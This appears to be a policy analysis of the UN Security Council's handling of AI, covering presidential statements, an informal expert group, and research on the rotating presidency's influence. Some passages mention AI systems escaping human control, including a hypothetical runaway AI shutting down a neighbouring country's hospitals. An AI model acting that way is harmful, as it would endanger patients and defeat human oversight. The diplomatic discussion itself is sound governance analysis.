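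In an invented example, a president might propose this sentence: "The Council expresses grave concern that advanced AI systems may escape human control, and calls for independent testing before their release." The United States would probably strike out the call for testing as a step towards global governance. Russia would ask why the General Assembly was not dealing with the matter, and China and several developing countries would want a reference to fair access to technology. Two weeks later the president might be left with: "The Council notes the opportunities and risks of AI, stresses the need to close digital divides and takes note of the work of the General Assembly." All fifteen members could accept this because it does not require anyone to do anything.

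Drafters also rely on "agreed language", phrases that the same governments have accepted before. A delegation can approve these without asking its capital again. New subjects have little agreed language, so the first text on a subject is the hardest to negotiate.

Estonia held an open debate on cybersecurity in June 2021 and prepared a presidential statement, which it discussed with the other members one at a time. According to Security Council Report, the draft expressed concern about malicious use of information technology, recalled that states' existing legal obligations apply online and praised the General Assembly's work. Members generally supported these aims but disagreed over the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with talks in the Assembly. Estonia dropped the draft.

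The wording on law could be contentious even though all five permanent members had already accepted that the UN Charter applies to what states do online. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a sufficiently destructive cyber operation can be an "armed attack", which would entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. Russia denies that states have agreed on this, and China wants to treat the question with prudence. Each side could suspect that the other would later use even a bland sentence about the Charter to support its argument.

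Given these difficulties, a president often does better to hold a debate without trying to negotiate a statement. The debate is certain to produce speeches and publicity, while negotiations take up the president's diplomats' time in their busiest month and may fail in public. A weak statement can even do harm, because its wording becomes the agreed language from which later drafters have to start.

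A country that wants something in writing can instead issue a joint statement with like-minded countries. Slovenia issued one on AI with Denmark, France and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of its Council term. The four recognised AI's potential for peace and security as well as the risks of using it irresponsibly, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. They didn't need the consent of the other eleven members, and the statement doesn't commit those members to anything.

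### India's statement on peacekeeping

India used its presidency to hold an open debate on technology and peacekeeping on 18 August 2021, and the Council adopted a presidential statement on the subject the same day. In the statement, according to Global Issues in 2026, members recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN missions, meaning that better equipment could let the same number of peacekeepers do more.

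India had an obvious interest in the theme as one of the largest contributors of UN troops. The theme was no longer new, since Russia itself had organised an open debate on trends in peacekeeping in June 2014 that covered the use of unarmed drones by the missions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. According to Security Council Report, some members welcomed the drones as protection for the troops, while others worried about sovereignty and who would have access to the data.

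The statement was politically safe because nobody could reasonably dispute the Council's right to discuss the equipment of missions it sends, and because it encouraged the UN to use technology without limiting any government's own. This is presumably why Security Council Report does not count it as a text on technology in its own right. Later drafters can reuse some of its agreed language about surveillance and data in peacekeeping, but it contains hardly any about the dangers of AI.

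### Switzerland's statement on science

Switzerland drafted the broadest of the three statements for its October 2024 presidency. It sent out its concept note on 1 October for a meeting on 21 October, in which no AI company took part. The meeting's verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security*, lists the briefers as the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, two scientists from Lausanne who worked in medicine and the life sciences, and the president of a Geneva organisation that advises on the governance of armies and police.

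In the statement, S/PRST/2024/6, the Council affirmed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law. It recognised that scientific fields are converging, which may speed up new capabilities and bring both promise and risk. It called for cooperation to close scientific divides and took note of the General Assembly's work.

Only one passage of the statement concerns what the Council itself will do. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically, especially their effect on peace and security. Security Council Report's accounts of the statement mention no deadline, regular report or new body for doing this. In March 2026 the organisation found that discussion of technology still depended on individual members choosing to raise it.

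The statement's value is more political than practical, because all five permanent members accepted it. A government that wants the Council to discuss AI can remind Russia that it agreed to more systematic attention to science. But eleven months after the statement, in Korea's debate, Russia questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate.

Switzerland probably succeeded where Estonia had failed because its subject was so broad. A sentence applying international law to "scientific developments" does not settle when a cyber operation counts as an armed attack. A more specific text would have been much harder to agree on in the autumn of 2024. That September, governments negotiating the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of a UN summit, removed a section on the misuse of digital technologies that included a call to identify and address the risks of military AI.

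### The counter-terrorism statement of September 2026

The Council adopted the statement that France had planned for the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that the Council released it after that day's meeting on terrorism. Global Issues reported that negotiations had been difficult over technology and the naming of particular groups. The final text addresses both. The groups it names include the Afghan branch of Islamic State, the Pakistani Taliban and JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

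The Council expressed deep concern that terrorists increasingly use new technology to recruit, incite, raise money and plan attacks. It mentioned the misuse of cryptocurrencies and the use of drones to attack infrastructure and public places and to smuggle drugs and arms. It also acknowledged that new technology can help governments fight terrorism, and emphasised that states need to cooperate against the misuse of such technology. The members promised to keep contributing to the global effort against terrorism, but news reports mention no new duty for states or task for a committee.

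It is unclear whether the statement mentions AI. The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* quotes a sentence about an "effective system" against terrorists' use of drones, satellites, social media and artificial intelligence, but attributes it to a press statement. Xinhua and Newsbeast describe a presidential statement and do not mention AI. The quotation may come from a different text issued that day.

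Twelve days later, under the same president, the same fifteen countries discussed AI systems escaping control and adopted nothing. At the terrorism meeting, the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, had called condemning terrorism "one of those few things we all do together". Governments can oppose terrorists' use of a technology without accepting any rule for their own armies or companies. That makes counter-terrorism the easiest way to get AI into a Council text, but it doesn't lead to any rules for AI developers.

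### The informal expert group

Greece and Latvia, with eight other Council members, announced the informal expert group on technology, peace and security in October 2026, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. The group first met on 18 November, during Latvia's presidency. In March, Security Council Report had recommended a group with the same name.

El Balad does not name the eight other members. Russia is probably not among them, since the same article reports Russia's reservations about treating AI broadly as a matter for the Council.

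At the UN, an "expert" is usually the diplomat in a country's mission who follows a particular subject, and who may have no technical training. The group will have to get its technical knowledge from the people it invites.

Its founders did not need the Council's permission, just as the founders of the climate expert group did not in 2020. The group is therefore quite different from a subsidiary body, which the Council creates under Article 29 of the Charter. The Counter-Terrorism Committee makes a good comparison because it already deals with AI:

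| | Informal expert group on technology | Counter-Terrorism Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Announcement by ten Council members | Resolution 1373 |
| Members | Those that wish to join | All fifteen Council members |
| Staff | The members' own diplomats | A permanent executive directorate |
| What it may do | Hear officials and specialists, compare notes, suggest wording | Review how states carry out Council resolutions, visit them with their consent, adopt guidance |
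| Decisions | None in the Council's name | By consensus of all fifteen |
| How it ends | Its members stop convening it | The Council decides to close it |

The Council's older expert group on women, peace and security shows that a body without powers can still be useful. Its members question UN officials about one country at a time, and the UN publishes a summary. In November 2023 the group discussed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where women standing for election faced hate speech online and in person. According to Security Council Report, participants learned that the UN mission had passed on specific incidents to the authorities and supported situation rooms to detect attacks on women voters and candidates. Diplomats who have heard such details can write more precise instructions for a mission. However, this group has a stronger formal basis than the one on technology, because the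 Council announced its intention to convene the group in a 2015 resolution.

### The New York University study

The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, published its study of the Council and AI on 9 September 2026, six weeks before Greece and Latvia announced their group. In the study, the Center assesses whether the Council's existing bodies are equipped to deal with AI in military operations, in civilian and "hybrid" attacks such as disinformation, and in the UN's own peace work.

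The researchers conclude that they are not. The Council was built to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct others can trace, but AI brings in private companies and systems that outsiders can't easily observe. Other parts of the UN have created scientific panels and regular reports on AI, but the Council has no systematic way of using them.

The study identifies five gaps. The expert group could help with some of them much more than others:

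| Gap in the Council | What the expert group could do |
|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise | Invite scientists and engineers regularly |
| AI considered only inconsistently in work on particular countries | Suggest questions and wording before a mandate comes up for renewal |
| Difficulty in attributing responsibility for AI-enabled harm | Hear existing evidence, but not investigate |
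| No developed view of when AI creates a threat to the peace under Article 39 | Discuss possible cases, but not make the finding |
| Slow use of AI in the UN's own peace work | Share experience, but not buy equipment or spend UN money |

Expertise is the easiest gap to fill. The General Assembly's scientific panel already exists, and the group could invite one of its 40 members every month without permission from Russia or anyone else. Monthly invitations would also be better than relying on whichever briefers a president chooses once a year.

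The group could also prepare for decisions under Article 39. Its ten governments could privately work through an imaginary incident, such as a runaway AI system that shuts down a neighbouring country's hospitals, and discuss whether they would call it a threat to the peace. Even if they disagreed, they would have thought about the question before they had to vote.

The group can't determine who is responsible for an incident. The Syrian chemical weapons inquiry had a Council mandate and professional investigators, but the Council punished no one based on the inquiry's findings, and an informal meeting of diplomats can't do more than that inquiry did.

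According to the study, a dedicated subsidiary body or a new agenda item would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists. This is true politically, but the legal requirements are less strict. Adding an agenda item is procedural, and creating a subsidiary body can be too. In 1959 the Council set up a subcommittee on Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, because the Council's president treated the question as procedural.

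Ten members launched the expert group, one more than a procedural vote requires. Some of them may have joined because the group was informal, so Greece and Latvia could not count on all ten in a vote. A formal committee created against the wishes of Russia or the United States would also be of little use, since Council committees work by consensus and the unwilling member would have a seat from which to block decisions.

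The study recommends adapting what already exists, through recurring briefings on AI, regular attention to AI in country analysis, better use of expert bodies to monitor violations involving technology, and a clearer understanding of Article 39. The expert group can start on most of these, but its advice will reach Council texts only if the penholders for each country use it.

In its March proposals, Security Council Report pays more attention to how poorly the Council keeps track of what it has already agreed. Besides the expert group, it wants the Secretariat to keep an *aide-memoire* that lists by subject everything the Council has agreed about technology. The organisation attached a first version to its report. The aide-memoire would save a president with one month and a small mission from searching through twenty years of resolutions for wording that Russia or the United States has accepted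 before.

### Continuity under a new president every month

The Council presidency rotates alphabetically, so members can plan with the presidents before and after them but can't choose who they are. Greece and Latvia could hand the expert group from one presidency to the next because no other member came between them in 2026. On 29 October the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, was due to chair a debate on emerging technologies and security at sea. Latvia's debate on technology and conflict resolution followed less than four weeks later.

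Governments that co-hosted informal meetings have kept raising the subject for longer. France, Greece and Korea, which hosted the April 2025 Arria-formula meeting on trustworthy AI, all later used a presidency to address AI or related technologies. France and Greece also signed Slovenia's joint statement. Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands helped by co-sponsoring the April meeting from outside the Council, since they had no Council term that would end.

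The expert group will lose Greece at the end of December 2026, about six weeks after its first meeting. Four other Council members leave the same day, so the group will lose between one and five of its ten founders, depending on how many of those four are founders. Latvia stays on the Council for another year but won't hold the Council presidency again this term, and it will need at least one new partner to run the group.

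Regular reports keep AI before the Council more dependably, since they fall due whoever is president. The Secretary-General reports twice a year on the threat from Islamic State. Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, presented the report in early 2026 and told members that AI was increasingly helping extremists to radicalise and recruit young people, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*.

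Committees also continue their work when the chair changes. In October 2022, when India chaired the Counter-Terrorism Committee, its members adopted a declaration in Delhi that promised guidance on terrorists' use of new technologies. The committee completed guidance on drones the next year under the United Arab Emirates, and later issued principles on financial technology under Algeria. Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, called these principles "a precious framework" as he prepared to hand over the chair, according to the United Nations' *Terror Threat Becoming More Complex as Extremists Harness New Technologies*. At the April 2025 meeting on AI, one member suggested that the whole Council could review new technologies periodically, as its committees do.

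Peacekeeping mandates offer a similar opportunity. In November 2026 the Council was due to consider renewing the mission in Abyei, a territory claimed by both Sudan and South Sudan, where drones had struck near an area that UN troops patrol. If a mandate asks a mission to report on drones or AI-generated disinformation, the Council returns to the subject with every report. The next mandate is usually drafted from the previous text, so the request tends to stay in.

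Sanctions panels can follow technology in the same way, but each needs regular renewal, which a permanent member can veto. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that had documented North Korea's cyber theft. Mandates and sanctions also deal with particular countries and armed groups, however they are worded, so no existing one gives the Council regular reports on a company that loses control of its own AI system.

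## What research shows about the presidency's influence

Every formal Council meeting on AI has taken place under a president that wanted one. The presidency may not be why those meetings happened, because the same governments could have asked for a meeting in another month. Judging how much the presidency adds requires a theory of what a chair can do and a way to compare months with and without an interested president.

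### Why governments give a chair power

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) asks why governments that guard their authority closely let one of them control the proceedings. He explains this by three problems that equals find hard to solve among themselves.

When many governments bring many proposals, they can spend all their time arguing about what to discuss. The problem is worse when a subject has several sides, as AI does. One majority may prefer a text on weapons to one on access to technology, another may prefer a text on company testing to the one on weapons, and a third may prefer the text on access to the one on testing. Every text then loses to another, and the argument can go on indefinitely. A chair who controls the agenda can prevent this by fixing the order and format of discussion.

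A chair can also help with bargaining. Governments hide what they would really accept, because admitting it invites others to ask for more. Talks can therefore fail even when every party would have accepted the same deal. A chair who hears each government in confidence can see where their positions overlap and draft a single text based on that overlap. Finally, a group needs someone to speak for it to outsiders, and the chair can do this.

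Tallberg calls the chair's three functions agenda management, brokerage and representation. They give the chair information that other members lack, such as how much each will concede, and control over who speaks, when and in what format. He assumes that chairs will use these advantages to serve their own governments as well as the group. Those interests often coincide. When France chose its briefers in September 2026, it gave members an orderly meeting and focused it on France's own concern about AI.

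Evidence from the European Union, where governments take turns in the chair for six months, supports the theory. Tallberg (2009) reports that governments used the office to exert influence, which made negotiations more efficient and affected who gained from the agreements. But he asks whether the EU is a special case. That doubt is serious for the Security Council, whose president has one month rather than six and no steady supply of laws to negotiate.

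### What limits the chair

The presidency's short term was deliberate. In *Parameters of the Chairmanship's Effectiveness*, Blavoukos, Bourantonis and Tsakonas (2006) recount that the commission preparing the UN's first meetings considered having a Council president elected on personal merit for between two months and a year, but rejected the idea and adopted an American proposal for monthly rotation. They conclude that the Charter's main drafters were wary of the president's powers.

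Rotation limits abuse because a government that exploits the chair soon loses it, and the governments it has annoyed later chair the Council themselves. Rotation also reduces continuity, because an outgoing president briefs its successor but can't easily pass on what members told it in confidence. Each month, the new president therefore has to regather much of the private information that makes a chair powerful in Tallberg's theory.

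The president is also expected to be impartial, but this norm is hard to enforce because the same diplomat chairs the meeting and speaks for a government. The rule on stepping aside lets the president decide whether to do so. Britain gave up the chair in 1975 when Iceland brought their fishing dispute to the Council. The United States kept the chair in 1958 when the Soviet Union complained about American bombers flying towards its borders.

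Blavoukos and colleagues, who relied heavily on the recollections of former presidents, expect a chair to achieve less when a subject matters greatly to some members, positions are far apart and everyone must agree. All three conditions apply to a presidential statement on controlling advanced AI. A meeting on the subject is much easier to arrange. On this theory, a president should have more influence over whether the Council discusses AI than over what it decides.

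### How conflicts reach the agenda

Most of the statistical evidence on the Council's agenda concerns wars. In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) followed 276 episodes of civil conflict between 1990 and the start of 2017 and measured how long each took to get a formal Council meeting. Just under 30% of the episodes got one.

They compared the episodes with survival analysis, a method common in medical research. It estimates the rate at which conflicts not yet on the agenda reach it, and how far different circumstances raise or lower that rate:

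| Circumstance | Change in the rate |
|---|---|
| A permanent member borders the country at war | Down 80% |
| Permanent members' arms transfers to the country are one standard deviation higher | Down 89% |
| An elected member borders the country | Down 40%, though less certain in some checks |
| At least four elected members are allies of the country | Up 214% |
| Civilian deaths are one standard deviation higher | Up about 67% |

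The permanent members evidently keep some wars off the agenda even though they have no veto over it. Elected members also have a considerable effect, which earlier research mostly ignored.

None of these figures measures the presidency's influence. Binder and Golub included the presidency only as a check, accounting for whether the president was a permanent or an elected member, whether it was an ally of the country at war, and how far it was from that country geographically and politically. Their findings stayed the same, so the presidency had not distorted their results on members' interests. But we can learn little from this check about what a president can do when it cares about a subject.

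In *Selective Attention*, Lundgren and Klamberg (2022) studied which armed conflicts the Council discussed between 1989 and 2019. Of 84 countries with armed conflicts, only 43 appeared in the Council's formal deliberations. Sudan's conflicts came up 244 times, while Sri Lanka's civil war, which was as long and as deadly, never did.

The two studies disagree about the effect of division among members. Binder and Golub find that it delays a conflict's arrival on the agenda. In most of their models, a one-standard-deviation increase in the differences among elected members lowered the rate at which conflicts reached the agenda by 35%. Lundgren and Klamberg find that conflicts over which members have opposing interests are more likely to come up. They reason that when interests vary widely, at least one member probably cares enough to insist on a meeting, and the procedure makes it easy to call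 one. Different measures may explain part of the contradiction, since Binder and Golub used general differences in how governments vote in the General Assembly and timed only a conflict's first appearance.

AI fits Lundgren and Klamberg's account better. China, Russia and the United States disagree about what the Council should do, but this has not stopped other members from calling meetings. Neither study's numbers apply to AI, however, because a war needs its own agenda item before the Council can take it up, while the Council has discussed AI under an existing umbrella item.

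### Votes under a like-minded president

Finke's *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council* tests the presidency itself. He started with 82,165 speeches made in the Council between 1995 and 2020 and kept the nearly 60,000 given by its members. A computer program then placed each member on a scale for each year, based on the words used in its speeches. Members at one end, such as Russia, favoured procedural and diplomatic language, while those at the other, such as the United States, talked more openly about attacks, atrocities and other countries' misconduct.

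Finke compared how far each member stood from the month's president with how that member voted. Almost 97% of individual votes in the Council are in favour, so he concentrated on the 191 of 1,602 drafts that drew at least one abstention or vote against. He classed 56 of these as dealing with acute security threats.

On those 56 drafts, a member that talked like the president had an estimated 81% chance of voting yes, while one that talked least like the president was more likely to abstain or vote no. On the other contested drafts, the chance stayed at 81% however similar or different the member and the president sounded. The pattern remained when Finke left out the presidents' own votes. He attributes it to timing, because members prepare urgent texts within one president's month but negotiate peacekeeping missions and similar projects for much longer.

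The result is interesting, but I would not rely on it heavily, partly because Finke identified urgency by looking for words such as "situation" and "conflict" in the titles. The Council uses titles like "The situation in Liberia" for years, so he may have counted some routine business as urgent. The line also reflects how governments speak rather than their opinions on any subject, and two governments that sound alike on Syria can disagree about AI.

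If Finke is right, a president has least influence over general rules on AI, because such rules need long preparation and cooperation from states outside the Council. A president would matter more after a sudden incident, when the Council had to agree on a response within days. Finke thinks a longer presidency might extend this influence to less urgent matters.

Allen and Yuen (2022), in *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*, argue more broadly that the Council's rules let its less powerful members influence what resolutions contain. In a review of their book, *Bargaining in the Security Council*, Johansson notes that they combine statistics with case studies and study what happens before meetings and votes as well as vetoes and adopted texts.

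In their account, the president's influence depends on publicity. The president can propose a public meeting, private consultations or no meeting at all, and will tend to choose whichever is likely to produce the resolution closest to its own wishes. A government that blocks a popular proposal in public suffers politically, at home or abroad. It can compromise in private with less damage. Finke quotes them as saying that a president can "sway the discussion more toward her preference" but can't keep a subject out of the Council permanently. Russia could therefore leave AI off its calendar in February 2027, but Portugal could raise it the month before and Trinidad and Tobago the month after.

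Case studies add examples of presidents who succeeded. Finke cites Poland, which used its 2018 presidency to hold two public meetings about protecting civilians and international law, and he traces resolution 2417 back to them. But researchers tend to pick such cases because they produced results, which makes it hard to know how often presidents try and fail.

Better records would help researchers compare what presidents attempted. Presidents are supposed to publish an assessment of their month, but *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, reports that the United States had issued none for its seven presidencies since 2017, and Russia none for its eight since 2015. Any comparison would therefore lack the accounts of two permanent members.

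### Elected members and the value of a seat

The International Peace Institute's *Lessons from E10 Engagement* (2022) found that elected members affect the Council's agenda on thematic issues when they act together. Some have also drafted texts on a subject and then passed that job to newly elected members. By this account, Greece and Latvia's cooperation on technology could matter more than either country's single month as president.

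According to *Beyond the Veto* (2021), the permanent members dominate drafting and agenda-setting well beyond what the formal rules give them, partly because other members anticipate their objections. This only partly conflicts with more encouraging research on elected members, who can have real influence on thematic issues even though the permanent members still control most of the texts on wars.

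A seat may also bring benefits that have little to do with the agenda. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) associates membership with a lower probability of militarised conflict. Chen and Wu (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, find that listed American companies import 16% more from a country when it joins the Council, and that the increase is larger when the country has more power over the agenda. This would suggest that the US government considers such power worth paying for. However, their December 2025 draft put the increase at about 1.8%. The estimate grew ninefold in five months, so it is not yet reliable, and it measures trade rather than the presidency's influence.

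### What alphabetical order makes possible

The presidency rotates in alphabetical order, so a government can't bring its turn forward when AI is in the news. This mostly lets researchers separate the president's influence from the Council's existing concerns. If the Council elected its president each month, members worried about AI might choose a president who shared their worry, and the worry would then have caused both the choice and the AI meeting that followed.

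This permits a simple comparison. Call a government that wants the Council to discuss a theme its champion. The effect of the champion's presidency on meetings is then:

**P(meeting | champion presides) − P(meeting | champion does not preside)**

Here P is the probability of a meeting on the theme in a month, and the vertical bar means "given that". If champions hold a meeting in half of their months as president and the Council holds one in a tenth of all other months, the effect is 40 percentage points.

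To read that difference as cause and effect, one has to assume that:

- the order of turns has nothing to do with events that would lead to a meeting anyway;
- the champions' months are otherwise like the rest;
- the researcher chose the champions without looking at who later held meetings;
- a champion's turn does not change what happens in other months.

The last assumption is that governments don't save meetings for their own presidency. A government might want exactly one AI meeting during its two years on the Council. It would request the meeting from another president if it had no turn of its own, but since it has one, it waits. The comparison then counts the meeting as an effect of the presidency, even though the meeting would have taken place anyway, on another date and with the government having less control over the guest list.

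### The AI meetings, month by month

From July 2023 to November 2026 there were 41 months and four formal meetings on AI, or five with Latvia's debate on technology and conflict resolution. The four countries that held the meetings specifically on AI all had at least one other turn:

| President | Turn with a formal AI meeting | Turns without one |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 2023 | November 2024, February 2026 |
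| United States | December 2024 | August 2023, March 2026 |
| Republic of Korea | September 2025 | June 2024 |
| France | September 2026 | January 2024, April 2025 |

Some of the presidencies in the last column included events on AI or related topics. South Korea held a debate on cybersecurity in June 2024, Britain held a briefing on ransomware that November, and France held an informal meeting on AI in April 2025.

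The four countries presided eleven times and held four AI meetings, a rate of 36%. In the other thirty months, the Council held no AI meetings, or one (3%) if Latvia's is counted. This puts the effect at 33 to 36 percentage points.

That rate is less impressive than it looks. The four countries are on the list because each held a meeting, so their rate was bound to be at least four in eleven. Selecting countries that had held a meeting on almost any other theme would produce a similar figure.

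It is fairer to identify champions by something they did earlier, but the result then depends on which earlier action is used. If champions are defined as countries that have already held a formal AI meeting, there are three later presidencies to examine: the United Kingdom's in November 2024 and February 2026, and the United States' in March 2026. None had an AI meeting, so by this definition the effect is negative. A government that has held one such meeting may see less reason to hold another, and the American government had changed since its meeting.

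Looking at the hosts of the April 2025 informal meeting on trustworthy AI gives the opposite result. France, Greece and Korea held the presidency for four months between May 2025 and November 2026, and two of those months included a formal AI meeting. The other fifteen months had none, or one if Latvia's debate is counted, so the effect is 43 to 50 percentage points. If meetings fell in random months, the chance that both would fall in the hosts' four months would be 3.5%. With Latvia's debate counted as a third meeting, the chance that at least two would fall in those months would be just under 10%.

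This is the best evidence for an effect, but both of those meetings took place in September, when leaders are in New York. Greece presided in May and October, and neither turn produced a formal meeting specifically on AI. Four turns are too few to show whether having a champion mattered more than the month. September alone was apparently not enough, since Albania and Slovenia presided in September 2023 and September 2024 without holding an AI meeting.

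AI's growing importance is another possible explanation. It fits France, which did nothing formal on AI in January 2024, held an informal meeting in 2025 and called in the company heads in 2026, after a summer of incidents. But it does not fit the United Kingdom, which held its meeting in 2023 and then let two presidencies pass without holding another, while AI became far more powerful. Meetings also did not become much more frequent overall, with two in the first twenty months and two or three in the next twenty-one.

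Any member could also have asked another president to hold an AI meeting, as the United States did for ransomware. No formal AI meeting came about this way. Governments seem to have waited for their own turn as president, which suggests that they value control of the chair. This does not show whether they would have gone without a meeting if they had never had a turn.

A proper test would be easy to set up because the order of presidents is public months ahead. Before 2027 begins, a researcher could publish a list of champions based only on past speeches and informal meetings, then count how often each president raises AI. A useful answer would take several years, because there is only one president a month and few of them would be champions.

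### Meetings and decisions

The same formula works for decisions, with "adopted text" in place of "meeting". The Council adopted no text devoted to AI in any of the 41 months, so the rate is zero whether or not the president championed the issue, and the measured effect is also zero. As with AIDS and climate change, the president can secure a debate but can't remove the objections that block a text.

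A debate can still contribute to a later text. In an exploratory study of how the Council reaches unanimity, Scherzinger rejects the idea that public debates only justify positions to outside audiences. Members may learn from a debate what others would accept, and use that when they next negotiate. The monthly comparison would miss this effect. If France's meeting in September 2026 led to a sentence on AI in a peacekeeping mandate eighteen months later, the comparison would credit the country that held the presidency by then.
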